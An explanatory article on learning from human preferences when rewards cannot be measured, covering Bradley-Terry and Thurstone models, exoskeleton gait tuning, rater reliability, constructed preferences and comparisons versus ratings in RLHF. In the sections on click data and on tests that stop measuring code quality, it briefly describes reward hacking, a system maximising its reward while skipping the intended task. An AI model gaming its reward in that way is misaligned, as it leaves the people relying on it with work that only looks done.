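# Learning from preferences when the reward cannot be measured, and where this arises

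## Rewards, preferences and the link between them

Preference-based learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from judgments that one result is better than another. Most methods that learn by trial and error need a number that measures how well each trial went. For some tasks nobody can supply that number, but people can still tell which of two results they prefer. Researchers in psychology and food testing developed the statistics for such tasks from the 1920s on, and engineers now apply them to search engines, assistive robots and language models.

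Choosing a gait for a walking exoskeleton is one case where the reward cannot be measured. Atalante, from the company Wandercraft, is a powered frame with 12 motorised joints for people with impaired legs. An operator can make its steps longer, quicker or wider, and the choice should depend on the wearer's comfort, which has no unit of measurement. A wearer asked to score one gait out of 100 has little to go on, since walking inside a machine is unlike anything she has done before, and she may give the same gait 60 today and 70 tomorrow. Once she has tried two gaits, she can say which felt better. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) uses these comparisons, asking the wearer after each trial whether she liked it more or less than the one before. Much the same question was used in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance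 Preferences* (2025), where walkers answered "Do you prefer A or B?" twelve times in a row.

### The terms

A reward function gives each outcome a number that measures how good it is. Usually the outcome is an action taken in some situation, called the context, and r(x, a) is the reward of action a in context x. For the exoskeleton, x is the wearer, a is the gait, and r(x, a) is how comfortable the wearer finds the gait. For a search engine, the context is the query and the action is a ranked list of results; for a language model, they are the prompt and the response. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each context. The best policy always picks the action with the highest reward.

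Direct evaluation means obtaining a numerical reward for a single outcome, by measuring something or running a check, without comparing it to another outcome. The classical bandit problem assumes direct evaluation is possible. A learner repeatedly chooses among options whose value it can learn only by trying them, and each try returns a numerical reward. The reward may be noisy, but this still counts as direct evaluation because the noise averages out over enough tries.

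A quantity that can be measured may not reflect what people prefer. Tucker and colleagues also recorded how much energy wearers of the Atalante exoskeleton burned, but could not infer from this which gaits the wearers liked, because the exoskeleton does the walking.

When a reward cannot be evaluated directly, researchers usually assume that it still exists and drives people's choices. This unobserved reward is called a latent reward. Researchers observe comparisons instead. A comparison is a judgment that one of two options is better, or behaviour that can be treated as such a judgment, such as a click on one search engine's result when the page mixes results from two.

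### From a reward difference to a probability

If a wearer always chose the gait with the higher latent reward, her answers would put the gaits in order and do nothing more. Real judges are less steady. Ask twice about two gaits that feel nearly alike and the answers may differ; ask about a smooth gait and a jarring one and they probably won't. So the frequency with which a judge picks a over b carries some information about how far apart the two lie. A link function makes this exact:

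P(a preferred to b in context x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

*Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of the model. The link function σ takes a difference in reward and returns a probability. In the standard versions, σ rises with the difference, equals one half when the difference is zero, and satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the chances of a beating b and b beating a add up to one.

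The most common choice for σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model. With a reward gap of 0, the probability of preferring the higher-reward option is 50%. It rises to 73% at a gap of 1 and 99.3% at a gap of 5. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 therefore adds 23 percentage points, while any increase beyond 5 adds less than one.

An older way of writing the same model gives each option a positive "worth" π, equal to e^r, and sets the probability that a beats b at π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)). *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyzes a taste test of four versions of one product. The second version has an estimated worth of 0.519 and the first 0.108, so the predicted probability that a taster chooses the second over the first is 83%. Tasters did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. The difference in reward between the two versions is ln(0.519 / 0.108),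 or about 1.57.

No taster in that test compared the third version with the fourth. The model still gives a 62% probability that the third would be preferred, because each version's worth is estimated from its results against other versions. This is the main benefit of assuming a latent reward. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, and each pair would need its own probability without some structure, but with a latent reward, 99 numbers are enough to calculate them all.

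Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. Bradley traced his interest in paired comparisons to sensory testing, where people judge tastes and smells. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the same formula for chess tournaments in the late 1920s.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many justifications for choosing the logistic curve over others. The first, taken from I. J. Good's work of 1955, is probably the easiest to check against intuition. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If a beats b at odds of 2 to 1, and b beats c at 3 to 1, then a beats c at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the log-odds for any pair must be the difference between two numbers, one for each option, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Only data can settle whether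 human judges' odds multiply in this way.

The other common link comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered people judging handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Each time an observer looks at a specimen, the excellence she perceives fluctuates around its most common level, and in a comparison she reports whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

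In present terms, option a feels like r(a) plus a random error, option b feels like r(b) plus another, and a wins when its total is higher. If both errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, then their difference is normal too, with standard deviation √2 · s. That gives

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (√2 · s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tucker and colleagues use this same expression for gait comfort. Thurstone read it in the opposite direction, from observed proportions to distances. In his simplest case, with s as the unit of measurement, two specimens lie 1.4142 times x apart, where x is the normal deviate that corresponds to the observed proportion. If observers prefer the first specimen 76% of the time, x is about 0.71 and the specimens are one unit apart.

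The two models are more closely related than their histories suggest. Hamilton and colleagues point to a result from the 1960s showing that Thurstone's model of fluctuating perceptions becomes the Bradley-Terry model when its normal errors are replaced with extreme-value errors. Choosing a link therefore means choosing the shape of the noise. The table below compares the two curves, with the Gaussian one scaled to lie as close to the logistic as possible (√2 · s = 1.702).

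| Reward gap | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Gaussian (Thurstone), stretched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The logistic and Gaussian links differ in a way that might matter only when the reward gap is large. At a gap of 5, the worse option still wins about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic link and about once in 600 under the Gaussian. Telling the two apart would take many lopsided comparisons, and in Bradley's experience they give very similar results in applications. Researchers tend to choose by convenience, and both links are used even within exoskeleton research. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lists a neural network trained in the Bradley-Terry framework alongside the approach of Tucker and colleagues.

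### What a gap in reward means

The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every gait for one wearer leaves all her probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the zero of the scale. This doesn't matter for choosing her gait, because the best gait remains the best. It is a problem for comparing the comfort of two wearers, because each wearer compares only gaits she has worn herself and so has her own zero.

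In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people choose the higher-reward option, whatever the options are. The gap reflects how consistently people choose one option over the other, not how much they care about the difference. Suppose one gait has a faint squeak, the other has none, and 99.3% of answers favour the quiet one. The model puts the two gaits 5 units apart, even if no wearer minds the squeak much.

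Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". He defined it as the spacing of specimens that makes perceptions on the scale follow a normal curve, so the normal curve was part of his definition and not a finding. He thought the definition could be tested, because a spacing that works for one specimen should also work for its neighbours.

People comparing the same options may have different reward functions. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven. Across both judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons. From these totals, the judges seem to have no strong preferences, when in fact they had preferences and disagreed. A single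 reward function fitted to the pooled votes describes neither judge.

A latent reward also rules out cyclic preferences. If a has a higher reward than b, and b has a higher reward than c, then a has a higher reward than c, so a judge who mostly prefers c to a doesn't fit the model. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) therefore begins its survey without assuming a reward, using only a preference probability for each pair of options. These probabilities can contain cycles, and assuming a latent reward is one way to exclude them.

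### Where the claim comes from

Statisticians used comparisons long before anyone built a learning system on them. Bradley describes paired comparisons as a way to design experiments "when no natural measuring scale is available". In 2009, Yue, Broder and colleagues gave the same reason for using comparisons in machine learning. Their paper, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, introduced a bandit problem in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. They recommended it for applications where rewards "have no natural scale or are difficult to measure", such as the quality of search results as users perceive it, the taste of food and the attractiveness of products. They contrasted these with web advertising, where revenue provides an explicit number.

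The survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues describes options whose quality is "hard or even impossible" to quantify, which covers two different situations. Taste is impossible to measure because it has no unit. Other quantities exist but are difficult to measure, and a better instrument or a larger budget might make it possible. The journal version, which Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021) published under the same title, describes numerical rewards as often not readily available.

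By 2023, researchers were applying the argument to language models. Mehta, Neopane and colleagues open their paper by saying that preference feedback matters where "direct evaluation of a reward function is not feasible". Their notable recent example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward learned from human judgments. In RLHF for a language model, raters see a prompt with several responses and rank them. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) makes the same claim in nearly the same words. "Not feasible" is a stronger claim than the 2009 phrase "difficult to measure", and Mehta, Neopane and colleagues take it as given.

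The claim is that nobody can evaluate the reward directly, but people can compare outcomes reliably enough for a system to learn from their answers. Each part needs its own evidence, because either can be true without the other. Thurstone applied his law of comparative judgment to lifted weights as well as to handwriting, even though a balance can measure weight directly. Taste has no natural scale, but fatigue can make tasters' comparisons less reliable, and Bradley cites it as a reason for giving them only a few samples at a time.

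Most of these papers rely on earlier work for evidence of the second half of the claim. Tucker and colleagues cite studies of information retrieval and autonomous driving in which preferences proved more reliable than numerical scores. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) cites several previous studies, and *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on training a language model with human feedback. All of this evidence is about how scores given by people compare with preferences given by people. It has little bearing on the first half of the claim, because some other measurement or check might still do better than a person's unreliable score out of 100.

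## How to tell whether a reward can be measured

Before turning to comparisons, a practitioner should name the reward, then look for a sensor, a log or a test that measures it. Naming it comes first because one activity can have several possible rewards. For walking in an exoskeleton, the reward could be low energy use, which a mask that analyses the wearer's breath can measure, or comfort, which the mask can't measure.

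### Four questions to ask

Once the reward has a name, four questions show what stands in the way of direct evaluation:

1. Is there a unit that means the same thing for every outcome and every judge?
2. If the recorded number went up, would the outcome have to be better?
3. Does the true outcome arrive before the next decision, at a price one can pay for every trial?
4. Can anyone write down the rule that turns the recorded facts into a score?

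Taste fails on the first question because tasters don't share a scale. One may give 7 out of 10 to a soup she loves, and another may give a 7 to a soup he wouldn't finish. A chemist can measure the salt in grams, but more salt improves a soup only up to a point, and that point differs between tasters. Better equipment won't help, because nobody can say what it should measure.

A search engine can log every click, but clicks don't reliably measure the quality of a result. People click on a result because it is good, because its title is sensational or because it is at the top of the page. Collecting more clicks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. A system that learns from clicks makes the error worse, since it will find whatever raises the number. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as reward hacking, in which a system maximises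 its reward without carrying out the intended task.

Five-year survival after a cancer treatment has a clear unit and nobody disputes what it means, but a system choosing treatments today would only learn how it did in five years. Measuring a reward can also be impractical for other reasons, for example when only a panel of specialists can evaluate an outcome and the system needs thousands of evaluations. Comparisons help with a late outcome only if people can tell early which option will turn out better. A doctor who prefers one of two treatment plans is predicting which will work better, and someone has to check such predictions against survival data before a system learns from them.

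The last obstacle is the lack of a formula. Suppose a robot hands people cups. Anyone watching can see which of two handovers was more considerate, but nobody knows how to weigh the speed, distance and grip force recorded by the robot's sensors against each other. If the robot earns a point for every centimetre the cup moves towards the hand, it may learn to thrust the cup at people. Engineers can sometimes solve this by adjusting the formula. Saha and Krishnamurthy write in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) that in personalisation this often takes domain experts months of trial and error, during which the system performs below its best.

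### Whether people can compare the outcomes

The case for comparisons also depends on people making them reliably. The easiest way to check this is to ask the same person about the same pair twice, some time apart, with the options in the opposite order the second time.

If a judge picks the better option with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 61% at a reward gap of 1, 79% at a gap of 2 and 91% at a gap of 3. Disagreement on a close pair is therefore normal, so the check should include some pairs that ought to differ clearly. If agreement stays near 50% even on those, the comparisons carry almost no information. Reversing the order matters because a judge who always picks the option on the left would otherwise agree with herself every time.

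In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating and reordering questions in this way, and also rewording them. They point out that consistency checks miss differences in how judges interpret a question. If one judge takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

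In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored, 136 differed by at least 15 points. This is evidence that scores can be unsteady, but it doesn't show whether comparisons would do better. For greetings they probably wouldn't, because someone with no reason to score a greeting 50 rather than 100 has little reason to prefer one greeting to another.

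In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

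This result is striking, but it does not quite test reliability, because nobody asked the participants to choose again. Some may have had a steady preference and a poor memory for text. It may matter more that the participants' choices in the study matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have matched about half. Some of that disagreement must come from real differences in taste, and some from pairs that were close. Still, anyone planning to learn from comparisons of chatbot text should run the repeat check on their own material first.

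### Three groups of tasks

The two conditions sort tasks into three groups. If the reward can be measured, the system should learn from the measurement. If it can't, but people can compare outcomes reliably, the system can learn from their comparisons instead. If neither condition holds, asking people for preferences won't give the system a reliable signal to learn from.

In that last case, the learned reward may look sound when it is not. Wu trained reward models, networks that predict the latent reward, on comparisons with half of the labels swapped at random, so that the labels contained no information. The models' scores still rose with the length of the response, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels. A team using such a model would get a ranking that looked reliable but was based partly on length.

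The table sorts thirteen rewards. Its placement of advertising revenue, taste and search quality follows Yue and colleagues. The other ten placements are judgments that a good repeat check could overturn.

| What counts as good | Group | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | Measurable | None |
| Code that passes its tests | Measurable | None, for behaviour the tests cover |
| Correctness of a machine-checked proof | Measurable | None |
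| Low energy use in walking | Measurable | None, with equipment to analyse breath |
| Taste of food | Comparisons | No common scale |
| Comfort of a gait | Comparisons | No common scale |
| Search quality as users see it | Comparisons | Clicks are a misleading number |
| A considerate handover by a robot | Comparisons | No formula |
| Short summary of a text the judge has read | Comparisons | No formula |
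| Open-ended advice | Comparisons if one answer is clearly better; otherwise often neither | No formula, and results come late |
| Survival five years after treatment | Neither, unless doctors' forecasts prove accurate | Outcome comes late |
| Long expert report, judged by non-experts | Neither | Checking the claims costs too much |
| Reply to "Hello" | Neither | No common scale, and little to prefer |

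Code and proofs belong in the first group because a program can check them without human judgment. AI researchers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward. The long report belongs in the last group because readers who can't check its claims have to compare it with other reports on something else, such as style. An expert with a week to read them could compare two such reports well, so the difficulty depends on the judge as well as the task.

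Open-ended advice is the hardest case to classify as measurable or not. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is plainly better, but doubt that they do on questions about values, such as whether a neutral answer on a controversial figure is balanced or evasive. One PRISM annotator scored the same neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model at 87 and later at 54.

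### A borderline case: bookings on a travel site

A site that ranks hotels for people visiting a city can measure its reward if the owner wants bookings. The unit is one booking, more is better by definition, the site logs each booking within seconds, and the formula is a count. The reward is noisy, but the noise averages out over enough visitors. A standard sample-size calculation shows that the site needs roughly 50,000 visitors for each version of the ranking to tell a booking rate of 3.3% from one of 3.0%.

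If the owner instead wants travellers to be glad they stayed where they did, every obstacle to measuring the reward appears. Guests leave review scores, but a backpacker and a business traveller give a 9 for different reasons. Bookings become a misleading measure, because a ranking that favours hotels with a low advertised price and a large fee on the final page can raise bookings while annoying guests. Someone who books in January for August won't know until August whether the choice was good, and may never tell the site. Nobody can write down how much street noise a given traveller will put up with for a shorter walk to the station.

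Comparisons solve only part of this. The site can show a traveller two hotels and ask which she would rather book. She may well answer consistently, but she is comparing descriptions, and she could compare the stays only if she had slept in both hotels.

The site could also mix hotels from two rankings in one list and see which ranking's hotels get booked, a method called interleaving. Turning bookings into comparisons this way doesn't make them less misleading, because the hotel with the hidden fee still wins.

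Bookings can therefore be measured, and the appeal of listings can be compared, but for most travellers, satisfaction with the stay can be neither measured nor compared. The owner can still learn something about satisfaction from complaints and refund requests, which reveal the worst stays, and from people who have visited the same city twice, who can say which hotel they liked better. The owner would have to check whether those repeat visitors resemble other travellers.

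### New instruments move tasks between groups

For most of history, mathematicians could check a proof only by having other mathematicians read it. A program can now check every step of a proof written in a formal language, which makes correctness measurable, but readers still have to judge whether the proof is illuminating.

Better conditions for judges can also make an unreliable comparison usable. Wu suggests asking judges to commit to explicit criteria before they choose. A non-expert who can't compare two long reports might be able to compare their individual claims if each came with its source. Saha and Krishnamurthy argue more broadly that redesigning a system to collect more reliable signals may be better than engineering a reward that doesn't match the system's long-term goals.

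A task can also stop being measurable. Passing a set of tests may be a reliable sign of good code as long as programmers write the code with other aims in mind. Once a system is trained to pass those tests, it may learn to handle only the cases they cover. The second of the four questions therefore needs to be answered again after training, even if the answer was yes before.

### Whether there is a latent reward to learn

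Many psychologists doubt that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, though the argument so far has assumed it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are mostly like the third umpire's pitches. On this view, people often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a system has no fixed latent reward to uncover.

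His main evidence is that two sensible ways of asking people which bet they prefer give opposite answers. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. The first bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the second. Among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

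A pan balance and a sliding scale, by contrast, put two objects in the same order because both respond to the same weight. According to Slovic, a question about money draws the gamblers' attention to the amounts of money, while the chance of winning influences them more when they choose.

The effect also occurs outside gambling. In a study of two road-safety programmes, 67% of participants chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

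Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments and still found reversals after controlling for them. Later experiments eliminated the effect, but in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Most people who compare chatbot responses or exoskeleton gaits don't work under such conditions. The options are also unfamiliar, and Slovic expects people to construct their preferences in such cases.

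The usual reply is that the latent reward is a set of numbers that summarises choices, not something in a person's head. If the numbers predict choices well, it doesn't matter whether the chooser consulted anything like them. One of Slovic's own results supports this reply. In a study he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. Choices can therefore be consistent enough for a single set of numbers to describe them, even when prices would require a different set. But those numbers describe choices made in one particular way, and the data give no reason to treat choosing as more truthful than pricing.

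A summary also depends on which options people compared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when something missing from the data, such as the judge's identity or mood, affects the answers. It proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs ranks options by their Borda score, the probability that people prefer an option to another drawn at random.

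Suppose 100 people compare three pieces of advice. Sixty rank A above B and B above C, while forty rank B above C and C above A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its score is 70%. The fitted reward puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would come first. The reward is a correct summary in both cases, but someone who reads it as "what people want" gets an answer that depends on whether C was included.

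A method can learn from preferences without assuming a latent reward. Saha and Krishnamurthy's method learns a preference probability for each pair of actions in each context, then looks for a way of choosing, random if necessary, that no alternative beats on average. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a by equal margins, it picks each a third of the time. The method allows for such cycles, but it still assumes that the probabilities don't change. If they change with the wording of the question, it has the same problem as a method that assumes a latent reward.

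Ghafouri and colleagues raise this point against the summary reply. They grant that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth learning. But the same 75% could come from someone who has no preference and tends to pick whichever option appears first, and we can't tell the two apart from a summary of choices.

They also argue that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. In a dataset where people scored how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower out of 100. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

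## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and other feedback

When nobody can measure the reward, a system has to learn it from people, and its designers have to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. People can compare two options, score each option on its own, demonstrate what they want or correct what the system did. Designers often choose comparisons because they believe people compare options more reliably than they score them. Mehta and colleagues cite *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, as evidence for this.

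"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" offers little support for the claim that people are more consistent when they compare responses than when they rate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that supplied no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Contractors also rated responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality, but the methods and results sections give no agreement rate for those ratings, so we can't tell whether comparing made the contractors more consistent. Ranking does produce many comparisons at once, since someone who ranks nine responses supplies 36.

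### What the experiments found

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested comparisons against scores in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 people, whom they randomly assigned either to score the items one by one or to pick the higher item from each pair. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items the person had scored higher, counting a tie as half an error.

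| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of 10 advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of 25 circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in 8 paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of 10 people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between 16 pairs of cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
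| Pitch of 10 piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of 20 image-search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often people disagreed with each other.

People made fewer errors on every task when they compared items than when they scored them. This is a little surprising, because two scores already show which item is higher. People probably don't compare items by scoring each one in their heads, since asking them to compare directly would then gain nothing. For example, most of us can see which of two circles is bigger without knowing what share of the box either one fills. Differences in how strictly people score can't explain the gap, because the researchers compared each person's scores only with that person's other scores.

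The advantage varied widely between tasks, though. It was 29 percentage points for distances but only two for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the experiments don't show how consistent each person's answers are.

People took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long to finish the scoring version, but it seems to have asked for twice as many judgments, since ten photographs need ten scores but only five comparisons if each appears in one pair. Shah and colleagues conclude from the times that comparisons are typically faster to collect. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses six Mechanical Turk experiments of this kind, and its response counts fit one comparison for every two items. On that basis, a tagline comparison took about 50 seconds and a tagline score about 34.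 The two kinds of judgment took similar times for ages, notes, circles and search results. A single comparison was clearly quicker only for spelling and distances, where a score requires counting or estimating a large number.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* also tests whether direct comparisons differ in pattern from comparisons derived from scores. The evidence for a difference was stronger on the tasks it classes as more subjective: ages, search results and taglines. This fits Slovic's finding that people can rank the same bets differently when they choose between them and when they price them. For taglines, the result does not show which pattern is closer to what people want.

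### How much noise a comparison has to remove

A comparison shows which item is better but not by how much, so it can be less noisy than a pair of scores and still provide less information. Suppose someone compares two nearly equal items by silently scoring both and naming the higher one. If the noise in her scores is normally distributed, her answer carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the gap that the two scores would have carried. A direct comparison is therefore more informative than two scores only if it reduces the standard deviation of the noise by more than 20%. If the items are far apart, the noise has to fall further, because nearly every answer favors the same item whatever the exact size of the gap.

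Shah and colleagues worked out a more general case, using Thurstone's model for comparisons and treating each score as the true quality plus normal noise. If raters spread n scores evenly over d items, the smallest average squared error that any method can guarantee is

d · σ_c² / n

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. For n comparisons, the error is some multiple of d · σ_o² / n, where σ_o is the noise in a comparison. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgments accumulate, so a bigger budget doesn't change which method is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) draws the same conclusion: the choice depends on the two noise levels and the range of true qualities, not on the number of items or judgments.

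The proof gives only loose bounds on the multiple. If the true qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σ_o is 2, it could be anything from 0.0001 to 281, which is too wide a range to settle most real cases. Shah and colleagues instead recommend running a pilot, in which a team collects a few judgments of each kind on items whose true values are known and estimates the noise in both. When they fitted models to their own data, comparisons gave better estimates on tasks where the comparison noise was low enough, but having fewer errors per judgment was not sufficient. If nobody can measure the reward, there are no known values, so the team would need a stand-in, such as the verdict of a panel that has had plenty of time.

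### When raters use the scale differently

Scores cause a further problem when several people supply them. Raters are miscalibrated when they give the same quality different numbers. Suppose Ann and Ben are marking three essays, and both think that A is the best and C the worst. Ann is strict and Ben is generous:

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's mark out of 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
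| Ben's mark out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

If both mark all three essays, the averages are 8 for A, 6.5 for B and 5 for C, which is the right order. But if Ann marks only A and B while Ben marks only B and C, the averages are 6 for A, 6.5 for B and 8 for C. This reverses the ranking, although neither marker misjudged anything. Two comparisons, A over B from Ann and B over C from Ben, would have given the right order.

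The usual correction is to subtract each marker's average from her marks. This works here, but it assumes that every marker received an equally good batch of essays. If a marker happened to read only two essays, both excellent, the correction would give the weaker one a below-average score.

Wang and Shah (2019) proved in *Your 2 is my 1, your 3 is my 9* that ratings can outperform rankings even when raters distort the scale arbitrarily, so the scores can be worth keeping as well as their order. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) write in *The Benefits of Diversity* that they know of no other work that argues for ratings over comparisons.

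A small example helps explain the result. Ann would give essay A 6 points and essay C 2, while Ben would give them 10 and 8, so both think A is better. A coin toss decides who marks which essay. Each marker sees only one essay, so there is no ranking to use, and a guess about which essay is better will be right half the time. Always picking the essay with the higher mark is also right half the time, because C wins 8 to 6 if Ann marks A, and A wins 10 to 2 if Ben does. But the gap is only 2 points when it favours the wrong essay and 8 when it favours the right one. The gaps must favour the better essay on balance, because each marker would give it more. So a better method is to pick the essay with the higher mark with a probability of 50% plus 5 percentage points for every point of the gap. This picks A 40% of the time when Ann marks it and 90% when Ben does, or 65% overall.

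Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*. In their model, every item has a score, every user has a threshold, and a user likes an item exactly when its score exceeds her threshold. All users agree on the true order and never make mistakes. Even so, one user can only split the items into those she likes and those she doesn't. The platform doesn't know anyone's threshold in advance, and it can't tell two items apart until it finds a user whose threshold lies between their scores.

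Ranking n items near-perfectly from likes provably takes a number of users that grows as n², whereas sorting them by comparisons takes a number of questions that grows as n log n. For 100 items, the formula for likes implies that about 10,000 users would leave the order of roughly one neighbouring pair uncertain, if users' thresholds for liking an item have the same distribution as the items' scores. Sorting 100 items takes fewer than 700 comparisons. A perfect ranking from likes would take infinitely many users on average, because two items' scores may be arbitrarily close.

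These results are compatible because they address different questions. Wang and Shah consider how to use scores that raters have already given, and show that the scores contain information beyond their order. Villemaud and colleagues consider what to ask raters for. They use the coarsest possible ratings, aim for a nearly complete ranking, and assume that comparisons are always correct, however close the pair. That last assumption favors comparisons, since real judges are least reliable on close pairs. In the essay example, asking Ann to compare A with C would have worked better than any clever use of the marks. Scores that a team already has are therefore worth keeping, but comparisons are the better choice when it needs a fine ranking.

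### What comparisons leave out

Suppose a service has to choose between two designs, A and B, for 100 people. Sixty would gain 1 unit of benefit from A and nothing from B, while the other forty would gain 5 units from B and nothing from A. A would win a vote by 60 to 40, but B would produce 200 units of total benefit and A would produce 60. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these votes would also rank A higher, and collecting more votes wouldn't change that, because votes don't record how strongly people prefer one design to the other.

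The sum of 200 is meaningful only if a unit means the same for everyone. Ratings don't guarantee this, as Ann's and Ben's marks show. Money provides a common unit, but a rich person may offer more for a small benefit than a poor person can offer for a large one.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) avoids the problem of adding up benefits across people by considering a single developer who must decide which of two language models is better overall. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other writes slightly better on two others. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though most developers would want the first.

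No method can always find a developer's preferred model from comparisons of individual responses. Two developers may agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter. Their comparisons will be identical, so any method must recommend the same model to both, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. Comparing whole models would avoid this problem, but a person might need weeks to decide which of two large models she prefers.

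To capture strength of preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, which make up the CardinalPrefs dataset, and reported that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer per pair than only choosing the better response. One high bid, 6.34, was for replacing the reply "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a proper explanation of data structures. A low bid, 0.13, was for a slightly more formal account of the nuclear family.

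In their most direct test, labelers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could consider all three together. A method trained on the payments agreed with the labeler's overall choice in 90.3% of 401 cases. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, agreed in 83.3%.

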